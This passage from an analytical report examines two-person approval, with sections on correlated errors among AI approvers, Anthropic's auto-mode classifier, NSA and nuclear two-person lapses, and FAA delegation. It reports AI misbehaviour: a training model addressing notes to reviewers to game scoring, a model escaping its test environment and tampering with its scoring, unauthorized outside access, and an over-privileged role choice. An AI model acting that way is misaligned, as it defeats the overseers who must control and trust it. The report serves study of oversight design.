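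Each additional model tends to help less than the one before. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes by the effective-number formula. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

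Average correlations between pairs of models can underestimate how often all the models in a large panel fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations. The finding rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model. A company that relies on unanimous approval should still count how often all its approvers are wrong together.

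### Have newer models become more alike?

AI models' mistakes probably become more alike as the models become more capable, though the evidence comes mostly from comparing stronger and weaker models rather than following the same families over time. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. Hossain and colleagues' results also support this. Adjusting for how hard small models found each question barely changed the correlation between the leading models' mistakes, so ordinary difficulty doesn't seem to explain the correlation.

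*The One-Word Census* (2026) tested successive model releases from six developers on questions with many acceptable one-word answers. Newer models gave more conventional answers, but the trend was no longer statistically significant once the researchers compared models of similar size. The test also measured conformity rather than error.

One exception is in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), where the errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model were almost unrelated across 62 tasks, with a correlation of 0.12. But a Claude model and a Gemini model had the highest correlation, 0.60, of the 36 pairs that Kohli compared. The two studies used different tasks and may have used different versions of the models, so a company can't assume that two models that make different mistakes on one task will also do so on another.

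Newer models can be better approvers even though their errors are more correlated. On the figures above, about 16% of bad requests would get past both approvers if they were small models, and about 5% if they were leading ones. The leading models share a larger fraction of their errors but make far fewer.

### Where shared errors come from

Shared training text is the most obvious source of shared mistakes. Developers use overlapping collections of books, code and web pages, so a popular misconception can reach many models. Outsiders can't easily test this because the leading companies disclose little about their training data.

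A model can also learn from another model's outputs, sometimes without buyers knowing. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

A model can pass traits to another model through outputs that show no visible sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and trained a second model on them, and the second model developed the same preference. Harmful tendencies passed between models in a similar way. The transfer generally worked only when both models had the same base model, the version that developers start from before further training. The experiments tested traits rather than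 approvals, but they suggest that an approver built on the agent's base model and trained on the agent's outputs may pick up the agent's tendencies, even if the developer removes visible mistakes from those outputs.

The evidence on fine-tuning, the further training that shapes how a model responds, is mixed. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. But when Hossain and colleagues gave three small models the same kind of reinforcement training, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This one method doesn't seem to explain the high correlation among the leading models, although their developers use far more training, of many kinds.

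Changing the prompt had little effect. Rewording the question or reversing the order of the possible answers left Kohli's panel at about 2.2 effective votes, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. Kohli didn't test instructions that give each model a different role. Until someone does, a company shouldn't count two copies of a model as separate approvers just because it told one to act as a strict security officer.

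### A person and an AI

People and AI models learn in very different ways, so pairing a person with a model might work better than pairing two models. Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice the figure for the nine models. Kohli drew each answer at random from a pool of 100 people, so the estimate doesn't account for habits that two particular colleagues might share.

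*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier research. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even if they share no flaw in reasoning.

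Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested mixed pairs more directly in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022). People and image-recognition programs separately identified objects in distorted photographs, and the researchers combined their answers statistically. A person paired with a program could do better than two people or two programs. This is good evidence that mixed pairs can share fewer errors, at least when each answers without seeing the other's answer.

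A person who approves an AI's proposal normally sees it before forming their own judgment, and the results in that setting are less encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When the person was more accurate than the AI, the two together tended to beat either alone, perhaps because such people know better when to overrule the AI.

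Most of those experiments required one final answer, so they don't show how often a person would stop a bad action when either party can refuse it. They do add to the case for having Ben check an invoice before he reads the agent's summary, although the AI's marks seemed to help radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial.

### Why an AI approver can still be worth having

A second leading model misses about 60% of the bad requests that the first one misses, so it catches about 40% of them. A person whose errors were independent of the first model's would have to catch more than 40% of bad requests to do better. An attentive clerk probably would, but somebody who approves everything within seconds wouldn't. If a company's human approvals have become a formality, an AI approver could be an improvement even if it makes many of the same mistakes as the first model.

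It is also easier to keep an AI approver's check independent than a person's. Nurses on a busy ward almost never followed the rule against sharing answers, but software can withhold the agent's conclusion from the approver every time. An AI approver also doesn't get tired or worry about annoying a colleague.

If an AI read 10,000 protected actions a day and passed the most doubtful 5% to people, the company would need to pay only six approvers working at Ben's pace, instead of 105. But they would never see the bad requests that the AI failed to flag, so this arrangement is better suited to recoverable payments than to copies of model weights.

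A company can choose its second model by testing candidates on its own requests instead of relying on brand names. If two models miss the same 5% of bad requests, a test with 200 planted bad requests would produce about ten joint misses, enough for a rough estimate. Proving that a pair almost never fails together is much harder. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments can't establish independence between programs at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need. To show with 95% confidence that two approvers jointly miss fewer than one bad request in a million, a company would need to test them on about three million realistic bad requests without a single joint miss.

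## What inspections and logs show about approvals in daily use

Inspection reports and logs come from working systems, where people are busy and nearly every request is harmless, whereas tests with planted requests measure approvers under designed conditions. Reports and logs can also show whether staff follow a two-person rule at all, which test designers usually take for granted.

### The NSA after Snowden

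Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, copied about 1.5 million sensitive documents from the computers of the US National Security Agency (NSA). After newspapers began publishing some of them in June 2013, the agency announced a two-person rule for its system administrators, who have far more access than ordinary users. According to the blog emptywheel (2016), the rule required two parties to be present for certain functions. Two-person access to data centers and machine rooms was one of 40 security measures the NSA started after the leak.

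Congress later asked for an audit. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of the 40 measures at four sites. The public got a redacted version in June 2017, after The New York Times sued for it, according to Savage's *Post-Snowden Efforts to Secure N.S.A. Data Fell Short, Report Says* (2017).

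| Measure | Verdict | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| New model for system administration | Done | Tiers of access that depend on the task |
| Count the administrators | Done | The NSA withdrew privileged access from users who didn't need it |
| Two-person access to data centers and machine rooms | Partly done | Unlocked server racks at three of the four sites, and no guidance on managing keys |
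| Two-stage login for administrators | Partly done | It didn't cover all administrators |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effective | It didn't cover all their activities |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective | Numbers kept rising once users could reapply |
| Fewer people allowed to move data on removable media | Not effective | Numbers rose over the following year |

The auditors read the sites' records, then tried the racks themselves and found some unlocked. Once two people are inside a room with unlocked racks, either can reach servers unrelated to the job, and the only safeguard is that the other person is watching. The records alone might not have revealed this weakness, because staff followed consistent procedures for authorizing entry to the rooms.

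The rule the auditors checked was also narrower than the phrase "two-person rule for administrators" suggests, because it only controlled who could enter the machine room. An administrator with network access could copy files from a desk elsewhere, where a second person at the door would not see the command.

In June 2015 the NSA told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of the 40 measures. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the agency had only partly completed some of those 34. Officials couldn't show how many privileged users there had been before the cuts, because they no longer had the spreadsheet with the count. They had made users reapply for access and reported the resulting count as a reduction, when they should have used it as the starting point for future reductions.

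The NSA replied that it had acted quickly in an emergency, that no plan removes every insider risk, and that its progress was "a good news story". The auditors accepted that some risk would remain but didn't change their findings. They didn't choose the four sites at random, so the audit can't show how common unlocked racks were across the agency. But the NSA still hadn't fully put its rule into practice after three years, despite its highly sensitive secrets, a recent disaster and pressure from Congress.

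### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. They may, but the rate alone doesn't prove it, because careful reviewers would also approve nearly every prompt if few were dangerous. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. Users who refuse 3% would then be refusing mostly harmless commands.

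Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to say no, though someone who rejects a plan may just want a different feature. The comparison with commands suggests that people pay more attention to plans, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they miss.

Planting bad requests is the most direct way to measure how carefully people review, but reading time is easier to collect. Someone who approves a 40-line script after one second hasn't read it, but a minute's delay proves little because the approver may have been doing something else. Companies can also count reversals, such as approved deletions that someone later had to undo. A low count might only mean that the agent seldom proposes anything bad, or that nobody has noticed the damage yet.

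Users' settings reveal more than their approval rate does. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. In those sessions the agent had standing access, and the log contained no approvals to judge.

### A test with planted commands

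Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding tasks. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%.

Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions instead. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands. Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only one of the two methods stopped, and the other figures here are calculated from those by subtraction.

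| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The top row shows that the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. These testers mostly noticed dangers that the classifier also flagged, even though people and AI models may think differently. That overlap matters for anyone who wants both a person and an AI to approve.

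The catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of that drop may be because people who click quickly are more likely to get that far. The 13.6% rate probably doesn't apply to developers guarding their own work, since the testers were using a test environment and would have lost nothing if a disk were wiped. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to show that its agent needs fewer interruptions. Even so, a company would be unwise to assume, without testing them, that its own reviewers catch 90%.

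### How the automated approver decides

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations and the contents of files and web pages it has read, so that neither the agent's arguments nor a forged document can influence the decision. When the engineers left that material in, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. AWS's advice to show human reviewers the agent's reasoning may therefore be wrong for AI reviewers, and perhaps for people too.

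A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage rechecks the flagged actions. In an early evaluation, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. The second stage cut that to 0.4%, but it also cleared some actions that the first had correctly flagged. Together, the two stages missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone.

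In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Consent is hard to judge for any second approver who wasn't party to the original instruction.

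Auto mode has also stopped serious mistakes inside the company. When somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and the classifier caught the mismatch.

Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison is consistent with the planted test but is weaker evidence.

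On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. It switches back to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### How experienced users supervise

Experienced users tend to let the agent do more between instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about 12 per instruction from an expert.

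The users who gave the AI more autonomy also got better results. Novices' sessions reached what Anthropic calls verified success, which requires evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, while the rate for users rated intermediate or higher was 28–33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

This suggests that good supervision depends more on precise instructions and on checking results than on approving each step. But the reasoning is partly circular, because Claude rated users as more expert if they gave precise directions, told it what to verify and corrected its mistakes. The study also measured success by whether people got what they wanted, so a session could count as successful even if the agent did something dangerous.

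### Amazon's case against human approvers

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told Lyons (2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*) that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an adequate one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to emergency-room staff, who respond to every alarm when they are new, but stop responding after enough false ones and eventually miss a real emergency.

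Amazon instead wants a named person to answer for each agent, as The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* explains. Every agent has its own identity, and the logs record which employee it acted for. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum level of privilege, and the system narrows its permissions further to suit the task.

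The falling catch rate among Anthropic's testers supports Brandwine's description of how attention fades. However, his remedy is incomplete, because knowing whose agent deleted a database doesn't restore it.

The best answer to rubber-stamping comes from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which suggests saving human approval for riskier actions. For medium-risk actions, it suggests letting the agent go ahead while keeping an operator informed. AWS also advises companies to watch their approval records for signs of fatigue and adjust what they send to reviewers, much as an emergency room would fix alarms that go off for no reason.

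Brandwine told Lyons that human approval should be used "judiciously, where you absolutely need it", so he and AWS differ mainly in emphasis. The Stack reports that AWS introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" after a disruption to one of its services, though AWS denied that an AI agent had caused it. AWS didn't specify who counts as a peer.

A separate dispute concerned outages at Amazon's online store. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times reported that an internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools and denied adding new approval requirements for engineers who use them. It said that in that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer apparently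 didn't check the advice against a better source.

### Reviewing code that Claude wrote

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. An engineer who used to spend five hours a week reading colleagues' changes would now need 40 hours to read them as closely, if her share of the reading grew at the same rate.

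Anthropic therefore has Claude review code as well. Its April 2026 risk update lists AI-assisted review of pull requests among the controls that can block an action. By August, an automated reviewer was checking changes to infrastructure code before they merged. The August post gives no catch rate for this reviewer. The 89% for auto mode isn't a substitute, because a clearly dangerous command is much easier to spot than a subtle flaw in a long program. A Claude reviewer may also share blind spots with the Claude model that wrote the code, as models from the same family often do.

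Auto mode makes code review more important. It lets the agent edit files within a project without consulting the classifier, on the grounds that someone can inspect the changes later. Business customers who adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests. At Nuro, a self-driving car company, agents work overnight and engineers find finished pull requests in the morning. The engineers no longer answer dozens of prompts, but they have more code to read at once and may read the last change less carefully than the first.

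A model that writes code can also try to influence the reviewer. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The company treated this as a sign that the model was learning to game its scoring, and discarded three days of training. Auto mode's classifier ignores the agent's explanations, but a person reviewing code normally sees the comments.

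### Warnings that people dismissed

Anthropic trains its models partly in reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. If a task lets a model score well by cheating, the model may learn to cheat elsewhere. Automated monitors flag possible flaws of this kind, and a person decides whether each one is real.

By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from broken tasks to opportunities to cheat. It returned the flagged environments to use only after repairs.

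On August 31, Anthropic disclosed that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It did not say how many warnings were wrongly dismissed. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning and expects to work more closely with the people who own the environments.

As an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic suspects, but hasn't shown, that flaws it failed to remove from real training contributed to incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside computers.

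Brandwine's false alarms are one possible explanation for the dismissals. If nine warnings in ten are false, a reviewer who dismisses all of them is right 90% of the time. The reviewers may also have felt pressure to keep training on schedule, but the post doesn't identify them or their employer. Either way, one person could apparently clear a warning alone. Requiring a second person to agree before an environment returns to training would add little work if warnings are rare, but a lot if the monitors are often wrong.

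### The bad approvals that nobody noticed

Anthropic could review the dismissed warnings because each had left a record, but there is no such record of flawed environments that neither the monitors nor a person noticed. The 52 real cases of overreach also exclude any that nobody noticed, because they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The classifier's true miss rate could therefore be higher than 17%.

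A company with two approvers can try to estimate how many bad requests both missed, using a method from biology for counting fish. It takes the bad requests the first approver caught and works out what share the second also caught. It then assumes the second caught the same share of all bad requests.

Anthropic's planted test is a check on this method because the true number of dangerous commands is known. The testers refused 143 dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 137 of those, or 96%. If auto mode had blocked 96% of all the dangerous commands, its 937 blocks would imply a total of about 978. Testers and auto mode together stopped 943, which leaves an estimated 35 that got past both, but the real number was 110. The estimate was too low because the method assumes that the two approvers err independently, and auto mode was especially likely to catch the commands that the testers caught.

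## Documented lapses in nuclear two-person control

Nuclear forces also have trouble counting errors that everybody missed, because their records contain only the lapses that somebody discovered. The best-documented lapse began on August 29, 2007, when airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota sent missiles carrying six nuclear warheads to a bomber, believing that colleagues had already removed the warheads.

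### The wrong missiles at Minot

The U.S. Air Force was retiring some of its cruise missiles and flying them from Minot to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Crews at Minot removed the warheads, and a B-52 carried twelve missiles at a time, six under each wing on a rack called a pylon. Supervisors had replaced one of the scheduled pylons with another whose parts would expire sooner. Maintenance crews prepared the substitute, but nobody added the change to the slides that supervisors used in their meetings, so the handling team went to fetch the original pylon, whose missiles still had their warheads.

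Several people should have noticed. The table combines the findings of Raaberg, the Air Force's investigating officer, in *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, with those of an advisory panel in the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008).

| Who had to check | What the rules required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Team that opened the shelter | Shine a flashlight through a small window in every missile and read the payload label | The pylon was outside after 22 minutes, too soon for a full check of the five pylons in the shelter |
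| Tow driver | Confirm the payload before connecting the trailer | By one account, he asked whether the pylon was "good to go" and accepted a yes |
| Munitions control centre | Confirm the weapons' status before allowing the move | The controller gave permission without opening the program that listed the warheads |
| Aircraft's crew chief | Verify the payload before accepting it | He or she did not follow the procedure |
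| Bomber's radar navigator | Check all 12 missiles | The navigator looked at one, on the pylon without warheads |

The two reports differ slightly on who had to check. The Defense Science Board says the crew chief did, while Raaberg says the control centre did. Both say that the crew that attached the missiles to the aircraft only had to confirm that each was set to "safe", and that the crew did so.

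While the team was at the shelters, the head of the maintenance bay raised the alarm, telling a supervisor by phone that this pylon had never been through her shop. The supervisor called the team, which told him that the pylon was on the schedule. After checking another schedule and notes on a whiteboard, he decided that the team was right and didn't call her back. The whiteboard notes came from a meeting that had used the faulty slides, and the other schedule apparently repeated the same error, so his three sources all rested on one mistake. Raaberg had no doubt that the bay head would have stopped the move if the supervisor had called her back.

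The navigator could also have taken a more reliable shortcut. Half of the 12 missiles had warheads, so checking one missile at random would have had a 50% chance of finding a warhead, and checking one missile on each pylon would have been certain to find one. The squadron had sent only the minimum crew, so two qualified navigators could not inspect the missiles.

The pylon left its shelter at 9:12 a.m. According to a timeline in U.S. Air Force briefing slides, the missiles spent the night on the bomber at Minot, flew to Barksdale the next morning and stayed on the aircraft until the evening. A crew at Barksdale then followed the procedure and found the warheads at around 8:40 p.m. They had gone unrecognized for about 35 and a half hours. The bomber's crew couldn't have armed or launched the missiles, but it could have dropped them in an emergency.

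### A failure of successive checks

Minot was mainly a failure of successive verification, in which one team after another is supposed to check the same object, and did not involve paired launch keys. The team seems to have met the two-person rule for entering the shelter, since Raaberg concluded that all its members went in together. Once the missiles were outside, everyone handled them as harmless, so nobody knew that a rule for nuclear weapons applied. An AI company's approval system could fail in the same way if somebody saved a copy of the model weights outside the folders the system protects, under a file name that did not identify them.

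The five checks weren't independent, because everyone started out believing the missiles were inert. A tow driver told Raaberg that he had skipped his check on the other pylon, whose missiles were in fact inert, because he was "under the impression that this package for sure was Tac Ferry", the name for missiles ready to fly without warheads.

Raaberg blamed a breakdown in "training, discipline, supervision and leadership" within the two bases' bomber wings, and described the supervisors' mistake as "too much trust and no verification". The Defense Science Board put more weight on changes over the previous decade or more. Attention to nuclear work had declined since the Cold War, and crews had gradually simplified their procedures without approval from above. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, with no other work in the shelter until it was complete, but crews had become used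 to connecting the trailer during it. A sheet of paper had replaced the placards and orange cones around inert missiles. Some airmen thought an instruction to "verify" the payload didn't require them to look at it.

The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signed handover, with serial numbers, each time bomber weapons passed from one crew to the next. The Defense Science Board wanted the requirement restored. Signatures alone would probably have done little, as the nurses' signed double-checks suggest, but copying a serial number from a missile at least requires a person to look at it.

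Raaberg found no clear sign of trouble in Minot's inspection reports since 1996, although he noted that most units had an "A Team" ready for the inspectors and kept other staff out of sight. In June 2007, however, a two-person handling crew failed an unannounced evaluation of how it entered the shelter and checked missiles. The sergeant on that crew did the same job on the day the warheads left.

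### Sleeping crews and open doors

Three missile officers at Minot fell asleep on July 12, 2008, while supposed to be guarding launch-code components. They were above ground, behind locked doors, waiting to return to base. HeraldNet's *Air Force missile crew falls asleep with launch codes* (2008) reported that the components no longer worked because the missiles already had new codes. The Air Force concluded that the components had stayed in locked containers, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that only the crew knew the combinations.

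A third person added no protection in this case, probably because all three were tired from the same shift. The lock still worked because it didn't depend on anyone being awake. The officers had reported the lapse themselves, but they lost their certification and part of their pay for two months, and six other officers received disciplinary letters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The punishment may have made other crews more careful, or more reluctant to report lapses.

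Two lapses in 2013 broke the two-person rule more directly, because underground launch crews had the blast door open while one officer slept. In April, an officer at Minot opened the door to a cook while the other officer napped. In May, an officer at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana left it open for a maintenance team while the other officer slept, according to Space Daily's *US officers left blast door open at nuclear missile posts*. Each time, only one qualified officer was awake near the launch controls, and nobody else could have recognized a wrong act by that officer.

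The officers' reactions are more worrying than the open doors. At Malmstrom, the officer who had been asleep lied about the door at first, then confessed and said that her commander had encouraged the lie (Associated Press, 2013). If her account is true, the person who should have reported the violation helped hide it. At Minot, one officer admitted having committed the same violation many times without getting caught.

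An intruder would still have had to get past armed patrols, cameras and a guarded elevator before reaching the door. But Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who wanted to abolish the land-based missiles, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that an open door might help outsiders reach secret codes. He said even a suspected theft could force the Pentagon to cancel codes, leaving the missiles unusable until it issued new ones.

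### The cheating at Malmstrom

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile officers at Malmstrom had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests, which covered launch codes, missile operations and orders to use the weapons. Investigators found the answers by accident while searching phones for evidence of drug use (Lowther, 2015, *A year later*).

By late March the case involved 100 officers, nearly half of Malmstrom's roughly 200 missile officers, and investigators had cleared nine of them, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). An earlier count, in Lieutenant General James Holmes's investigation report, had confirmed 79 of 88 cases. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that most of the 79 had received answers or other test information, while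 five had only known about the cheating and not reported it. Four officers were at the centre of the exchange, and some of the messages dated back to November 2011.

The pass mark was 90%, but crews felt they had to score 100% because commanders sometimes decided promotions on test scores alone. Officers took three tests a month, each with about 30 questions. Someone who knew 98% of the material would almost never fail a test, but would get perfect scores on all three in only about one month in six. The officers who cheated therefore didn't need the answers to pass. When officers across the missile force retook the exam, 95.6% of 472 passed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*, though that figure doesn't show how the accused officers did.

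The demand for perfection may have been partly a reaction to the 2007 Minot incident. The Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps* traces the policy that mistakes were unacceptable at least as far back as that incident. Holmes concluded that demanding a "zero defect" culture had worsened morale and encouraged dishonesty. If so, the response to the breakdown in checking at Minot helped to cause another.

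Holmes's report also found that commanders pressed for high scores while quietly tolerating help for officers who might fall short. In its survey, 60.2% of respondents agreed at least to some extent that their squadron leaders knew of improper behavior, according to Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*. The investigation found no commander who knew about these particular exchanges, but a leader can suspect that crews help each other without seeing their text messages.

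### Two keys in the hands of one group

The two-person rule relies on each officer to recognize a wrong act and report it, and the cheating on tests at Malmstrom cast doubt on whether officers would do either. Because officers shared answers, the tests were a poor measure of what the second officer knew. The reliability program requires officers to report problems with a colleague, but when the Air Force questioned Malmstrom's crews in January 2014, 17 officers admitted knowing about shared test material and none had reported it, according to Air Force Global Strike Command.

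If 91 of 200 officers were implicated and the Air Force had paired crews at random, about 70% of crews would have included at least one implicated officer, and about 20% would have had two. In the crews with two, neither officer could have reported the other without risking exposure. They might still have stopped each other from doing something far worse. Someone who won't report a shared test answer may well refuse to help with an illegal launch, because the stakes are far higher and friends won't excuse it as a favor.

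A second officer from the same group was therefore a weak safeguard against habits the group accepted. She had taken the same tests, wanted the same promotions and would have had to keep working with any colleagues she reported. An approver at an AI company is in a similar position when she belongs to the requester's team and everyone on that team takes the same shortcut.

The Air Force removed nine commanders at Malmstrom and accepted the resignation of the officer in charge of the missile wing. It also began recording test scores only as pass or fail and planned to judge crews more by their work in the field. These changes reduced the reason to cheat, but they didn't give crews a partner from outside the group.

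Officials said that the cheating hadn't spread to the two other missile bases. Investigators had held focus groups there and surveyed every crew member about compromised tests, but officers who had kept quiet for two years had little reason to confess. When reporters asked about forensic searches, Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson said only that the evidence from the phones hadn't led to another base.

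### Malmstrom in October 1962

Scott Sagan found evidence that officers at Malmstrom rigged their Minuteman missiles during the Cuban missile crisis so that they could launch them immediately on their own. The officers bypassed safety rules meant to prevent a launch without authorization from Washington, according to Connor's *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*. Sagan said that somebody altered the evidence during a later investigation to keep higher authorities from learning what the officers had done.

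The officers presumably wanted to be able to fire before a Soviet attack destroyed their missiles, and may have thought they were doing their duty. This is harder to guard against than a lone traitor, because several loyal people with the same goal can agree that a safeguard is an obstacle. In a crisis, they are also likely to feel the urgency to fire at the same time. Today's crews need unlock values as well as keys, which should make a similar workaround much harder.

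The details are hard to establish because the evidence was altered, and the account rests largely on Sagan's research. But it fits a pattern in the better documented cases, in which the people responsible for a safeguard also controlled much of the information about whether it was working.

### What the absence of an unauthorized launch shows

No unauthorized launch of an American nuclear missile is known. That counts in favor of the whole system, which doesn't depend on any one pair of officers. The codes were in locked containers when the crew slept, and the open blast doors were behind other defenses. The Union of Concerned Scientists found that only one or two things went wrong in most past nuclear incidents, so many posed no serious risk by themselves. It also found that such failures were frequent, and warned that they leave fewer working safeguards for a crisis.

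The record is much weaker evidence about the two-person rule alone. American crews have stood watch over long-range missiles since 1959. Assuming the chance of an unauthorized launch was the same every year, 67 years without one rules out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above about 4%. The real chance may be far lower, but a record this short can't prove it. The record would also be the same if nobody had ever seriously attempted an unauthorized launch.

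Known lapses don't give a reliable rate either. The cheating came to light through a drug investigation, and the 2008 crew reported itself. Official lists can miss even famous cases. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Safety and the Saga About the Missing Bent Spear*, after Minot the command in charge of the bombers gave a researcher a list of its nuclear incidents since 1992. The list had no entries under "Bent Spear", the serious category to which news reports had assigned the Minot case.

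Less public information is available for the years since 2020. The Air Force dismissed the head of Malmstrom's missile maintenance group in 2024, according to *Air Force Commander of Nuclear Missile Maintenance at Malmstrom Fired After Investigation* (2024), but the dismissal alone isn't evidence that anyone broke the two-person rule. The Air Force kept the blast-door requirement in its 2023 safety rules, but that doesn't show whether crews follow it more closely than they did in 2013.

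## Delegated aircraft certification and outside review of AI developers

In the United States, airlines can't fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves its design. This approval should be a check independent of the manufacturer. But manufacturers' employees do much of the approving on the FAA's behalf, an arrangement called delegated certification. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

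### Why the FAA delegates

American law has let the FAA delegate certification work for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do it too. The main reasons are expertise and the volume of work. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than any official could, and they far outnumber the officials. When an international panel reviewed the 737 MAX in 2019, Boeing had about 1,500 delegates, while the FAA office that oversaw them had 24 engineers, or about one for every 63.

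A delegate checks, for example, whether test results show that a system meets a safety regulation. The FAA is supposed to review the riskier parts of that work, have its own engineers, not delegates, review new or safety-critical designs, and then issue the certificate. Boeing pays and supervises the delegates throughout.

The FAA used to appoint each delegate and deal with them directly. Under a program the agency created in 2005 and fully introduced in 2009, Boeing appoints and manages the delegates, and its managers and advisers pass information on to the FAA. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that delegates used to know they would lose their livelihoods if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check had gone.

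In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The tasks delegated in between included safety documents for the flight-control software MCAS.

### What each side knew about MCAS

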